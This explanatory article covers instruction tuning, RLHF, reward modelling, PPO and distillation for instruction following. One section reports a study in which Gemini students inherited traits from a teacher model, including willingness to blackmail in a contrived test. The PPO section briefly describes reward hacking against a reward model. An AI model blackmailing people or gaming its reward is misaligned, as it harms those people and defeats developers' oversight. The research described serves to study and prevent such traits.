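# Instruction tuning and RLHF for instruction following, and what they leave unresolved

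## What instruction following means and how models are trained for it

Instruction following is the ability of a language model to do the task a person writes down, in the way the person asks. It comes from further training after the model has learned to predict text. In instruction tuning, developers train the model on instructions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train it further on people's judgements of which answers are better. OpenAI combined the two in InstructGPT, a version of its GPT-3 model announced in January 2022. Later assistants have gone through longer and more elaborate versions of the same procedure.

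### Why a base model may not answer

A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Given a prompt, the text a user supplies, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A sampling program picks one and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats until it picks a token that marks the end. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers who use language models, explains that a base model therefore treats an instruction as text to complete. Its training does not distinguish instructions from any other kind of writing.

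*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced InstructGPT, gives an example of GPT-3 continuing an instruction instead of following it. The prompt, a single sentence in French, asked for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 produced three more writing prompts, such as one for a story about a child who wants to know all about the games of the gods and another for a story about a young man who has an adventure in a distant age. This is quite a good continuation, since a web page with one writing exercise may well list others, but it is useless as an answer. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, explained a similar failure in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) by saying that the model guesses at a pattern as "if this was text on a random webpage".

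Ouyang and colleagues note that GPT-3 could perform such tasks with more careful prompting, so the failure does not show that it lacked the ability to write about frogs. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) described the new training as something that "unlocks" capabilities already in the model. The reason it gave was that the training used less than 2% of the compute and data of the original run, which left little room to teach anything new.

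The later training is no longer small enough to support that argument. In *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, a lecture at Cornell University, Nathan Lambert (2026) showed an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis of how Anthropic and OpenAI together divide their computing power. Between early 2024 and the end of 2026, the share going to the later training rises from 5% to 55%, while the share going to the original text prediction falls from 67% to 7%. Even so, the later training may mostly draw out what is already there.

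### The request and its constraints

Suppose a council's press officer pastes in a long report and types above it: "Summarise this council report for residents in exactly three sentences and at most 60 words, use the word 'budget' twice, and use no commas."

The request is the task the user wants done, here a summary of the report for residents. The constraints are the conditions the answer must meet, and this prompt has four: the number of sentences, the word limit, the repeated word and the ban on commas. An answer can fulfill the request but break a constraint, as a clear, accurate summary in four sentences would. It can also meet all four constraints but tell residents nothing useful, as this one does: "The council wrote a report. The report mentions a budget. A budget is a plan." That answer has three sentences, fifteen words, two uses of "budget" and no commas.

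Researchers distinguished early on between constraint satisfaction, which is whether an answer meets the constraints in the instruction, and response quality, which is how well it carries out the request. Ouyang and colleagues hired labellers who recorded whether each answer failed to follow the correct instruction or task and, separately, whether it satisfied a constraint such as "Write your answer in 2 paragraphs or less." The labellers also rated each answer's overall quality from 1 to 7.

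The line between a request and its constraints is not always clear. "For residents" fits better with the request, because judging whether a summary suits residents means reading it with them in mind, whereas a few lines of code can count commas. But it could also be treated as a constraint on vocabulary and tone, and plenty of ordinary constraints ("keep it friendly", "don't sound defensive") need a reader's judgement too. Any method that relies on counting leaves such constraints out.

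### Demonstrations, comparisons and checks

Post-training is all the training that follows the base model. Lambert's lecture divides it into three methods, typically applied in this order. Instruction tuning, or supervised fine-tuning (SFT), uses demonstrations. Someone writes a good summary of the council report, and the model learns to predict it token by token, just as it learned to predict web pages. Preference training, of which RLHF is the original form, uses comparisons. The model produces two summaries, a person or an AI judge marks one as better, and the training makes answers of the better kind more probable. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses a program called a verifier to check the answer, for example by counting the sentences or looking for commas, and the model earns a reward when the answer passes.

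In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy. The term comes from older work on robots and games, where it means the rule that assigns probabilities to possible actions. Here, the actions are the model's possible answers.

These signals carry different information. A demonstration provides one acceptable answer but no information about how bad the alternatives are. A comparison ranks alternatives but combines every consideration into one verdict. If a labeller prefers a warm and fluent summary with a stray comma in it, you can't tell from the label whether they minded the comma or never saw it. A check determines exactly whether the comma is there, but it also gives full marks to the comma-free summary that told residents nothing.

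### How the recipe changed between 2022 and 2026

The three methods were not all introduced at the same time, and their proportions have changed a great deal. Most of the figures below come from the survey of training recipes in Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Those for the newest model come from the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) by the Chinese company Xiaomi.

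| Model | Stages after the base model, in order |
|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | Instruction tuning on about 13,000 prompts; a reward model, which learns to score answers, from comparisons on 33,000 prompts; reinforcement learning against that score on 31,000 prompts |
| Tülu 3 (2024) | Instruction tuning on about 1 million examples; preference training on about 1 million pairs of answers; RLVR on about 10,000 prompts |
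| DeepSeek R1 (2025) | Tuning on over 100,000 worked examples of reasoning; RLVR at large scale; tuning on about 800,000 filtered samples; reinforcement learning with both checks and preference scores |
| MiMo-V2-Flash (2026) | Instruction tuning on millions of samples; separate training of specialist models; distillation of the specialists into one model |

Tülu 3 added the check as a small last stage. DeepSeek R1 made it the main part of training, chiefly to improve reasoning, and then repeated instruction tuning so that the model could also handle general questions. By 2026 many developers had stopped training every skill in one sequence. They train separate models for skills such as coding and search, then merge them by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another.

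Xiaomi's engineers wanted to avoid what they call the see-saw effect, where improving one skill makes another worse. NVIDIA gives a related reason in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). It first ran a single RLVR stage over everything from software engineering to safety and instruction following, and found that as the number of task types grew, each contributed only a few samples to each training batch, which weakened the training signal for each skill. Lambert and Timbers (2026), in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, add an organizational reason, that separate teams can build specialists in parallel, which suits a large company.

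The merging usually takes a form called multi-teacher on-policy distillation. The model that is to become the final product, the student, writes an answer to a prompt. The specialist for that kind of prompt, the teacher, then processes the student's answer and gives, at each position, its own probabilities for the next token. For every token that the student wrote, the training computes

log (teacher's probability) − log (student's probability)

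and raises or lowers the student's probability for that token accordingly. Say the student, in the middle of the council summary, writes a comma to which it had given a probability of 0.20, and a teacher well trained on such constraints gives it 0.01. The difference of the (natural) logarithms is about −3, a strong push against a comma at exactly that spot. Where student and teacher agree, the difference is zero and nothing changes. Averaged over the student's own answers, the quantity is the negative of the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another.

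The advantage over ordinary reinforcement learning is that the teacher scores each token. A verifier typically returns one reward for the whole answer, so the training has to work out over many attempts which tokens earned it. The student also learns from its own mistakes, since the teacher scores text the student produced. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek compares the two models' probabilities over the entire vocabulary at each position, because an estimate from the chosen token alone is noisy and often makes training unstable.

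Developers place instruction following at different points in such a pipeline. Xiaomi teaches the basics of it in the first stage, instruction tuning. NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Ultra on it in the shared RLVR stage, then built a "model usability" teacher for formatting, such as producing valid JSON, citing a document in a given style or following instructions about headings and layout. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes only two specialists, one for reasoning and tool use, the other for helpfulness, safety and conversation.

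Comparisons are now used somewhat less as a training signal. For tasks that no simple program can check, DeepSeek-V4's developers replaced the usual reward model, which turns human preferences into a single score, with rubrics that list criteria for an answer. The model being trained also judges answers against these rubrics. This method falls between a comparison and a check, because a rubric can list the comma as a separate criterion, but a language model rather than a program decides whether the answer meets it.

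Developers have not settled on a standard sequence. Lambert and Timbers point to MAI-Thinking-1, for which Microsoft combined specialist models by ordinary fine-tuning on their written answers and then returned to reinforcement learning. NVIDIA used the teacher-based merge for only one of the two models in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026). *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (2026) calls the choice of how to order the training stages and how long to run each the "composition problem" and describes it as poorly understood. That seems right, because developers have published many sequences that work but far less on why one should work better than another.

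### Closed, open-weight and fully open models

How much outsiders can learn about these recipes depends on what the developer releases. With a closed model, such as Claude or the current GPT models, users can only send prompts to the company's computers and receive answers. With an open-weight model, such as DeepSeek's, anyone can download and run the weights, which are the numbers adjusted during training. A fully open model also comes with its training data and code. Lambert uses Tülu 3 as his example of a post-training recipe published this way.

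People often treat the last two as the same. James Landay, who directs Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), objects to this in HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026), where he calls releasing only the weights "open distribution". Someone with the weights can test a model as much as they like and train it further, but they cannot look up which demonstrations it learned from or which constraints its verifiers checked. Technical reports provide some of this information for open-weight models. Lambert writes that full training details for the leading closed models remain unpublished.

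### Two questions that training leaves open

One question is why models still struggle to satisfy several constraints at once. Ouyang and colleagues already listed this among InstructGPT's simple mistakes, citing a request for ten films made in the 1930s and set in France. The conditions in the council prompt are hard to meet together because they all apply to the same few words, even though each is easy to state and check. If a draft has three sentences and one comma, splitting the sentence at the comma makes four sentences. Rewording it to keep three may push the total past 60 words or remove one of the two uses of "budget". The model also produces text from left to right, so unless it drafts and revises before answering, it can't change the first sentence to suit the third.

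The other question is what explains any lead that closed models have in following instructions. Their developers may have better data, meaning better demonstrations, more careful preference labels, or a wider range of constraints to train on. Or they may have better algorithms for learning from the same data. Outsiders can't easily separate the two explanations, because published recipes reveal much more about algorithms than about data. Distillation between companies makes this harder still. The demonstrations for Tülu 3, an open model, came partly from OpenAI's closed GPT-4o, so training on them passed along some of whatever advantage closed models had in 2024.

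## Instruction tuning: training on demonstrations

For instruction tuning, developers collect instructions from chatbot users, paid writers, older research datasets or another language model, and pair each with an answer written by a person or a model.

### From a demonstration to a loss

A program first puts each pair into a chat template, a fixed layout that separates the user's words from the model's. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses a common template, which consists of a marker that opens the user's turn, the instruction, a marker that opens the assistant's turn, the answer, and a token that marks the end. The wording of the markers hardly matters, since the researchers reached the same conclusions when they replaced "user" and "assistant" with meaningless letters. When someone later types a prompt, the chat program fills in the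 template up to and including the assistant's marker, and the model continues from there. The model is still completing text, and in text with this layout an answer always follows that marker.

Call the prompt x and the tokens of the answer y₁ to yₙ, with the end token as the last of them. Training adjusts the model's weights, θ, to minimize the negative log-likelihood of the answer,

L(θ) = − Σₜ log p_θ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

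averaged over all the demonstrations. Each p_θ is the probability that the model gives to the demonstrated token, given the prompt and the demonstrated tokens before it.

Suppose the prompt is the council report followed by "What does it propose?" and the demonstrated answer is "A smaller budget". With the end token that makes four tokens. Before training, the model might give them these probabilities:

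| Token | Probability | −log (probability) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| smaller | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| budget | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| end token | 0.90 | 0.11 |

The loss is the sum of the last column, 3.32. This equals −log 0.036, where 0.036 is the probability of the whole answer. The training step raises the raw score of each demonstrated token in proportion to 1 minus its probability, so it raises the score of "smaller", with a weight of 0.9, much more than that of the end token, with a weight of 0.1. If the probability of "smaller" rises to 0.40 and the others stay the same, the loss falls to 1.94.

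The sum includes only the loss on the answer's tokens. The model still reads the prompt, since every probability depends on it, but the training program multiplies the loss on the prompt's tokens by zero, which is called masking. Without masking, a council report of several thousand tokens pasted into the prompt would account for nearly all of the loss, and training would mostly improve the model's prediction of such reports. Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) set the "prompt loss weight" to 0 for their training runs in *Self-Instruct*. But masking may not always be the best choice. Hewitt and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Shi and colleagues, who did better by training on the instruction and answer together.

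The training loss has to include the end token. Li, Yuan and Xu (2026), in *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement*, report that training code at the Chinese company Baidu masked the loss on this token during continued pretraining, not instruction tuning. The model's score on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, fell by almost half to 25.14. The model often gave the right answer and then kept writing. After they restored the loss on the end token, the score rose to 66.44 on the same data.

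### Old datasets rewritten as instructions

The first large experiments tested whether a model trained on some tasks would follow instructions for others. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) took 62 public datasets, for tasks such as translation and sentiment analysis, and wrote ten instruction templates for each. They sorted the datasets into twelve clusters by type of task and held clusters out in turn, so a model tested on inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another) had trained on no inference datasets. With no examples in the prompt, the resulting 137-billion-parameter model, FLAN, beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets.

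They also tested whether the gains came from the instructions or only from training on many tasks. They trained one version on bare inputs and outputs, and another with only the dataset's name in front of each input. Both did substantially worse on unseen tasks than the model trained with instructions. Instruction tuning improved the models of 68 and 137 billion parameters on unseen tasks but hurt those of 8 billion and below, possibly because learning some forty tasks used up a small model's capacity.

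A month later, *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021) cast doubt on that explanation. It introduced T0, an 11-billion-parameter model that matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 datasets from four types of task held out of training, despite being about one-sixteenth the size. T0 differs from FLAN in its architecture, its base model and its prompts, which 36 volunteers wrote in deliberately varied styles. Training on more prompts per dataset raised the median score on unseen tasks and made the model less sensitive to wording. The organizers replaced prompts that required explicit counting, so a condition such as "exactly three sentences" was unlikely to be included.

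Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) built a larger collection of tasks in *Super-NaturalInstructions*. Eighty-eight contributors supplied 1,616 tasks, each with a definition and examples of right and wrong outputs. The team trained Tk-Instruct, an 11-billion-parameter model, on 757 English tasks and tested it on 119 others. It beat the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT by 9.9 points on ROUGE-L, which measures the overlap between an answer and a reference answer. Some of that lead is probably because Tk-Instruct had trained on instructions in the same style as the test and InstructGPT had not.

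### Fewer and cheaper demonstrations

Writing 1,616 task definitions takes a lot of people, so *Self-Instruct* used GPT-3 to write most of its data. It started with 175 tasks written by people. At each step, GPT-3 generated new instructions from a prompt containing eight examples, six written by people and two from its earlier output. GPT-3 then wrote inputs and answers for the new instructions. A filter removed any instruction too similar to an existing one, and the final dataset had 52,445 instructions. GPT-3 scored 6.8 on the Super-NaturalInstructions test before training on this data and 39.9 after, compared with 40.8 for an early InstructGPT model.

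When one of the researchers checked 200 samples of the data, only 54% had a valid instruction, a suitable input and a correct answer. Training on this flawed data still raised the score a lot, which suggests that much of the gain came from learning what an answer looks like. Before this training, GPT-3's output was mostly irrelevant and repetitive, and it did not stop where it should have.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, took the opposite approach and used a small, high-quality dataset. They picked 750 questions and answers from websites, including Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and added 250 more examples, 200 of which they wrote themselves in a uniform, helpful tone. They trained a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on these 1,000 demonstrations, with no reinforcement learning. Crowd workers compared its answers with those of other models on 300 prompts, and judged LIMA's answer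 equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4 and 65% of those with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. LIMA also did better than the same base model trained on 52,000 machine-written examples.

People preferred GPT-4 in the other 57% of cases, so the first figure is less impressive than it sounds. Still, the experiment showed that a thousand examples can turn a base model into a decent chatbot. In further tests on a smaller model, filtering the answers for quality raised helpfulness by half a point on a six-point scale. Varied questions also helped, but adding more examples of the same kind did little.

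### Does it teach a format or an ability?

Zhou and colleagues concluded from this that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that later training only teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used" with users. They called this the superficial alignment hypothesis.

Hewitt and colleagues produced the most striking evidence in its favour. They trained Llama-2-7B on LIMA's answers with the instructions deleted. In comparisons scored by a judge model, it beat a normally tuned version 43.3% of the time, where 50% would mean equal quality, while the base model won 2.4% of the time. The base model evidently could already match answers to instructions to some extent. It assigned a higher probability to the right answer than to an answer to some other instruction in 80.4% of cases, slightly more often than the tuned model did.

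Models could follow instructions even without training on suitable answers. A model trained only on poems won 22.9% of comparisons and wrote ordinary prose when asked for a recipe or a biography. Training on chess games did not help. The researchers then kept the weights fixed and used three rules to adjust the base model's probabilities: make the end token gradually more likely, penalize repetition, and shift the probabilities of 15 words. With those rules, Llama-2-7B won 24.4%. Some base models' pretraining data includes instruction data, which would make these results less surprising, so the researchers repeated the main experiments on an OLMo model whose developers had not deliberately included any. The results were similar.

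An earlier experiment pointed to the same conclusion. Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, removed everything from task definitions except the permitted outputs, or gave the model examples with wrong answers, and found that training on these worked about as well as training on the originals. With little training data, the instruction-tuned model reached 43% exact matches on classification tasks, compared with 42.6% for random guessing among the permitted labels and 30% for the untuned model. These findings are in tension with FLAN's, where removing the instructions substantially reduced performance. The difference may be that the stripped definitions still listed the permitted outputs, which is most of the information a model needs for classification tasks.

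The objection to the hypothesis is that a preference test rewards what a format provides. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) trained one copy of Llama-3-8B on LIMA's thousand examples and another on a thousand worked school mathematics problems. On new problems, the LIMA copy got 14.7% right and the other got 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o judged the two sets of answers side by side, it preferred those of the less accurate LIMA copy in 84.4% of cases.

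They also counted errors as the training set grew. Formatting mistakes levelled off after about 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning mistakes kept falling, and accuracy followed a power law in the number of examples. The pattern was less regular for instruction following than for mathematics or coding.

The evidence is mixed on whether instruction tuning can add facts to a model. Raghavendra and colleagues found that a model already tuned for multi-step reasoning became better at using news from after its pretraining. But *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites several studies in which forcing new knowledge into a model during instruction tuning made its answers less consistent and more likely to be made up.

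Part of the disagreement comes from loose terms, since "knowledge" and "capability" can mean almost anything. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced them with a measurable quantity, the length of the shortest program P that reaches a score δ on a task T when it can use a model with weights θ:

C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score(P with θ) ≥ δ }

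The program contains whatever someone must add to the model, such as a prompt, compressed training examples or a small set of extra weights. If a short program is enough, most of what the task requires was already in the model. Nobody can compute the length of the shortest possible program, so the researchers searched for short programs using all three methods and reported the shortest they found as an upper bound.

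No base model tested solved more than 29.6% of the school mathematics problems unaided, but a program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to 72.2%. On IFEval, a test whose constraints code can check, the base version of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reached its best score, 68.5%, with a program of about 25 million bits, or three megabytes. That was roughly five times the size it needed for its best score in mathematics. After Olmo's full post-training, increasing the program size beyond about 10,000 bits made little difference on either test. This reduction in the size needed is partly by design, because Olmo's developers had included training data for both tests.

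Three megabytes is very little compared with the terabytes of pretraining data, which supports the hypothesis, but it is much more than a style should require. Because these figures are upper bounds, the gap between mathematics and constraints may reflect the search as much as the tasks. The two sides of the debate mostly measured different things. A few hundred demonstrations are enough to make a base model answer like an assistant, but meeting stated conditions reliably takes much more training, and the experiments that impressed people in 2023 and 2024 hardly tested that ability.

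Newer training recipes can divide the work between instruction tuning and reinforcement learning. In *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026), researchers gave a one-billion-parameter OLMo model only enough instruction tuning to learn the form of an answer, then used reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning. They expect larger models to need even less instruction tuning, but they have not tested any larger models.

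### Choosing answers, teachers and mixtures

In 2026, cost rarely limits a developer to 1,000 examples rather than a million, because a strong model can write the answers cheaply. The harder decisions are which model to use as the teacher, which of its answers to discard, and how much of each kind of task to include.

The choice of teacher has a legal side. In *Harnessing the Power of David against Goliath*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) noted that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all restricted the use of their models' outputs for developing other models. Training on such outputs anyway has become one way to investigate what the closed models' lead consists of. To avoid closed models, Wang, Wang and colleagues took existing text as the answer, had an open model write several instructions that might have led to it, and kept the instruction that made the answer most probable, measured by the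 same loss as above. On Super-NaturalInstructions, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 45.0 when trained on the filtered data, 40.3 without the filter, and 44.0 with the same number of human-written instructions.

Their experiments also show why the mixture matters. A model imitates the length of its demonstrations as well as their other features, and most answers in Super-NaturalInstructions are a few words long. Training on that dataset raised the model's score on the Super-NaturalInstructions test from 9.9 to 44.7 but cut its score on a test of long answers from 13.2 to 7.7.

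*Fixing It in Post* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) compares the instruction-tuning data of Tülu 3, about 940,000 examples, with SmolTalk, about 1.1 million examples that developers at the company Hugging Face assembled for small models. Both rely on answers generated by models, including Qwen2.5-72B for parts of SmolTalk. The researchers used Llama-3.3-70B to label nearly every example by type of task and by the quality of the prompt and the answer. They found that 95% of the Tülu 3 examples were single exchanges, and that the set was strongly biased towards mathematics and code. In SmolTalk, 70% of the examples were longer conversations, and the set had more editing and creative writing.

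They first tried keeping only the best-rated examples from Tulu and SmolTalk, using a tenth of the data. With a Llama base model, this gave a lower IFEval score (64.4%) than either Tulu (66.0%) or SmolTalk (65.7%). The quality filter had removed many of the requests for advice and information that seemed to teach instruction following. They relaxed the filter to bring back 3,000 examples of the underrepresented kinds, and this improved the IFEval score of a small model but not of Llama. Applying the relaxed recipe to the full data produced TuluTalk, which has 808,000 examples. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B and includes an older data mixture, Orca.

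| Training data | IFEval (%) | Average of 14 benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 12.5 | 41.7 |
| Orca | 57.7 | 47.7 |
| SmolTalk | 74.5 | 51.4 |
| Tulu | 74.1 | 50.3 |
| TuluTalk | 74.8 | 51.6 |

TuluTalk scores highest on IFEval, but its lead of a third of a point is too small to show that its recipe is better. Its main advantage is that it performs as well with 14% fewer examples than Tulu and 27% fewer than SmolTalk. Orca scores at least 16 points below the others. Replacing a weak mixture therefore raises scores substantially, while selecting carefully from two good ones mostly reduces computing time.

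### Traits that pass from the teacher

Developers also filter training data to remove behaviour they don't want, but this works less well than one would expect. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?*, published in June 2026 by an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, traced three odd traits of Gemini models: doubting that the year is 2026, being willing to blackmail someone in a contrived test, and showing distress when a user repeatedly told the model it was wrong.

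The team trained several copies of the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on the same 10,000 prompts, with answers from different teachers. The prompts came from the instruction-tuning data of Olmo 3, a model without these traits. Copies that learned from Gemini 3.1 Pro showed date confusion and blackmail. Copies that learned from Olmo's original answers, or from the Chinese models Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1, largely did not. The distress depended more on the prompts than on the teacher.

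Next, the team looked for the examples that caused the date confusion. In 734 of the 10,000 prompts, one of the answers mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's answers to those prompts with Olmo's removed the confusion, but deleting the prompts and keeping Gemini's answers to all the others did not. They found the same pattern for blackmail with 540 prompts that involved role-play. After deletion, the teacher's remaining answers still shape how the model behaves on the kind of prompt that was removed, whereas replacement answers demonstrate a different behavior on those prompts.

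It is unclear why the remaining answers transmit the trait. They may contain mild versions of it that no filter catches, or the model may infer from them a whole character that has the trait. Anthropic had earlier found that a teacher model can pass traits to a student through data with no visible connection to those traits, but only when the two share a base model. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash don't, so Google DeepMind regards its results as evidence against this effect, known as subliminal learning, as the explanation.

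These traits matter because later training may not remove them. In *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026), Google DeepMind applied only instruction tuning to two Gemini base models and compared the results with the finished products. The instruction-tuned and finished versions scored about the same on most safety tests. The team warns against assuming the same is true of other companies' models, and one reader replied that Google's later safety training might just be weak.

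Neither experiment tested ordinary constraints. But if a teacher tends to open with a pleasantry or exceed a word limit, deleting the worst examples may well leave the habit in place.

### What the loss does not mark

The habits pass on because the loss treats every token of a demonstration as something to imitate. For the same reason, it is a blunt way to teach constraints. Take the council prompt again: three sentences, at most 60 words, "budget" twice and no commas. A good demonstration might be:

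"The council will cut its budget by four per cent next year. Libraries will close on Mondays but bus routes will stay the same. Residents can comment on the budget until 30 June."

It meets all four constraints in 33 words. If each word, each full stop and the end token count as one token each, the loss has 37 equally weighted terms, none labelled with the constraint it serves.

Many writers would put a comma after "Mondays", so the model might give a comma there a probability of 0.6 and "but" 0.2. Training raises the probability of "but" and lowers that of the comma, as the ban on commas requires. It would make the same correction, however, if the prompt had never mentioned commas and the writer had left one out by chance. The word "but" also contributes only 1.6 to the loss. If the model gave "Libraries" a probability of 0.01 at the start of the second sentence, that word would contribute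 4.6, though it has nothing to do with any of the constraints.

The other conditions are no easier to locate. The three-sentence limit shows up mainly at the end token, where the model might otherwise have begun a fourth sentence. No particular token reflects the 60-word limit, since a 33-word answer would also have met a limit of 40.

A model can still learn to follow a ban on commas, because its probabilities depend on the prompt. When some demonstrations include the ban and others don't, the words "no commas" in a prompt become the best predictor of a response without commas. Learning this takes many contrasting examples, which is one reason developers now build training data around specific constraints.

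An error in a demonstration does more direct harm. If the writer of the summary had mistakenly put a comma after "Mondays", training would make the model more likely to use commas when a prompt forbids them, and the rest of the summary would contribute to training as before.

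## Training on preferences: reward models, PPO and DPO

Unlike instruction tuning, which can only train a model to imitate good answers, preference training also uses worse ones. Each example is a preference pair, made up of two answers to the same prompt and a label for which is better. In RLHF, developers sample several answers to each prompt from the instruction-tuned model and have people compare them. They fit a reward model to the comparisons, then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

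### From comparisons to scores

Take the council prompt again, with its three sentences, limit of 60 words, two uses of "budget" and ban on commas. Suppose the instruction-tuned model writes two summaries. One is fluent:

"The council plans to cut its budget by four per cent next year, so libraries will close on Mondays. Bus routes will not change. You can send in your views on the budget until 30 June."

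The other is stilted:

"The council budget falls by four per cent. Libraries close on Mondays, and bus routes do not change. Comments on the budget are open until 30 June."

Both summaries have three sentences, stay under 60 words and use "budget" twice, but the fluent one contains a comma. A labeller who reads for meaning may well pick it anyway, making it the chosen answer, y_w, and the stilted summary the rejected answer, y_l.

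The reward model is a language model with a different last layer. Instead of a probability for every token, it outputs a single number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and an answer y. To connect these scores to the labels, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. It sets the probability that a person prefers y_w at σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. The loss for one pair is

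L = − log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

Suppose the reward model scores the fluent summary 1.2 and the stilted one 0.4. The difference of 0.8 implies a 69% chance that a labeller prefers the fluent summary, and the loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37. If the labeller had picked the stilted summary, the same scores would give a loss of 1.17, and training would change the scores much more, moving them towards each other. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change it. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by shifting the scores so that the labellers' demonstrations averaged 0.

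For InstructGPT, labellers ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, which is quicker than judging pairs one at a time. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. These pairs overlap heavily, and when the researchers shuffled the pairs from all prompts into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. Processing all the pairs from each prompt together prevented the overfitting.

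### Raising the score without drifting away

The next stage trains the policy to maximize

E[ r(x, y) ] − β KL( π ‖ π_ref )

The expectation is over prompts x and answers y that the policy π writes. The reference policy, π_ref, is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, normally the instruction-tuned one. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between π and π_ref, and β sets its weight. In practice, the training program subtracts β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) from each answer's score. With β at 0.02, the value used for InstructGPT, an answer that is 22,000 times more probable under π than under π_ref loses 0.2 points.

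Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty. First, the reward model was trained on answers like those the reference policy writes, and its scores are only reliable for similar answers. Without the penalty, the policy would eventually produce strange text that the reward model scores highly by mistake, which is a form of reward hacking. Second, the penalty keeps the answers varied, since the policy would otherwise tend to collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. When Ouyang and colleagues varied β, labellers rated the answers poorly at both 0 and 2, and highest at about 0.01 to 0.02.

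The usual algorithm for this stage is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) developed at OpenAI and tested on simulated robots and Atari games. The policy generates answers to a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores them. A separate network, the value model, estimates at each token the reward still to come. Training makes an answer's tokens more probable if the answer does better than the estimate (a positive advantage) and less probable if it does worse. The value model matters because prompts differ in difficulty, so a score of 0.8 can be above the estimate on a hard prompt and below it on an easy one.

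Generating answers requires a lot of compute, so PPO runs several training steps on each batch. It uses a clip to keep those steps from changing the policy too much based on a small sample. Once a token's probability has moved by a set fraction, typically 20%, in the direction the advantage favours, moving it further no longer improves the objective for that batch. Suppose the policy gave a comma a probability of 0.20 and the summary containing it scored below expectations. Lowering the probability improves the objective only until it reaches 0.16. If other updates push a probability the wrong way, however, the clip does not limit the penalty. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best run gets 1, Schulman and colleagues got an average of 0.82 with the clip and −0.39 with no safeguard.

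The KL penalty is still needed because the clip only limits how far the policy moves from its state just before the current batch, and many small clipped steps could add up to a large change. The penalty measures the policy's total distance from a fixed reference.

### What InstructGPT gained and lost

Ouyang and colleagues applied the whole procedure to GPT-3. They hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, after a screening test, to write the demonstrations and rank the answers. The reinforcement learning used prompts without labels. Most prompts came from customers trying out earlier versions of the model in OpenAI's web interface. More than 96% were in English, and nearly half asked for open-ended writing.

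The labels were noisy. Two labellers agreed on about 73% of comparisons, and most comparisons had only one labeller. The reward model correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labellers whose data it had trained on, and 69.6% of those made by other labellers. Its predictions therefore matched a labeller's choices about as often as another labeller's choices would, which is probably close to the highest accuracy possible with such data.

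In the best-known result, labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. At equal size, InstructGPT won 85% of comparisons with GPT-3, and 71% when GPT-3 had examples of instruction following in its prompt. These figures reflect the combined effect of training on demonstrations and on preferences, because GPT-3 had no instruction tuning, although people often cite them as evidence for RLHF. A fairer test of the preferences is the comparison with a 175-billion-parameter model fine-tuned only on demonstrations, which InstructGPT won 73% of the time.

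It also beat versions of GPT-3 tuned on the FLAN and T0 datasets, 78% and 79% of the time. The researchers attributed this to the datasets consisting largely of tasks that are easy to mark, such as classification and question answering. Those tasks made up only about 18% of what customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up 57%.

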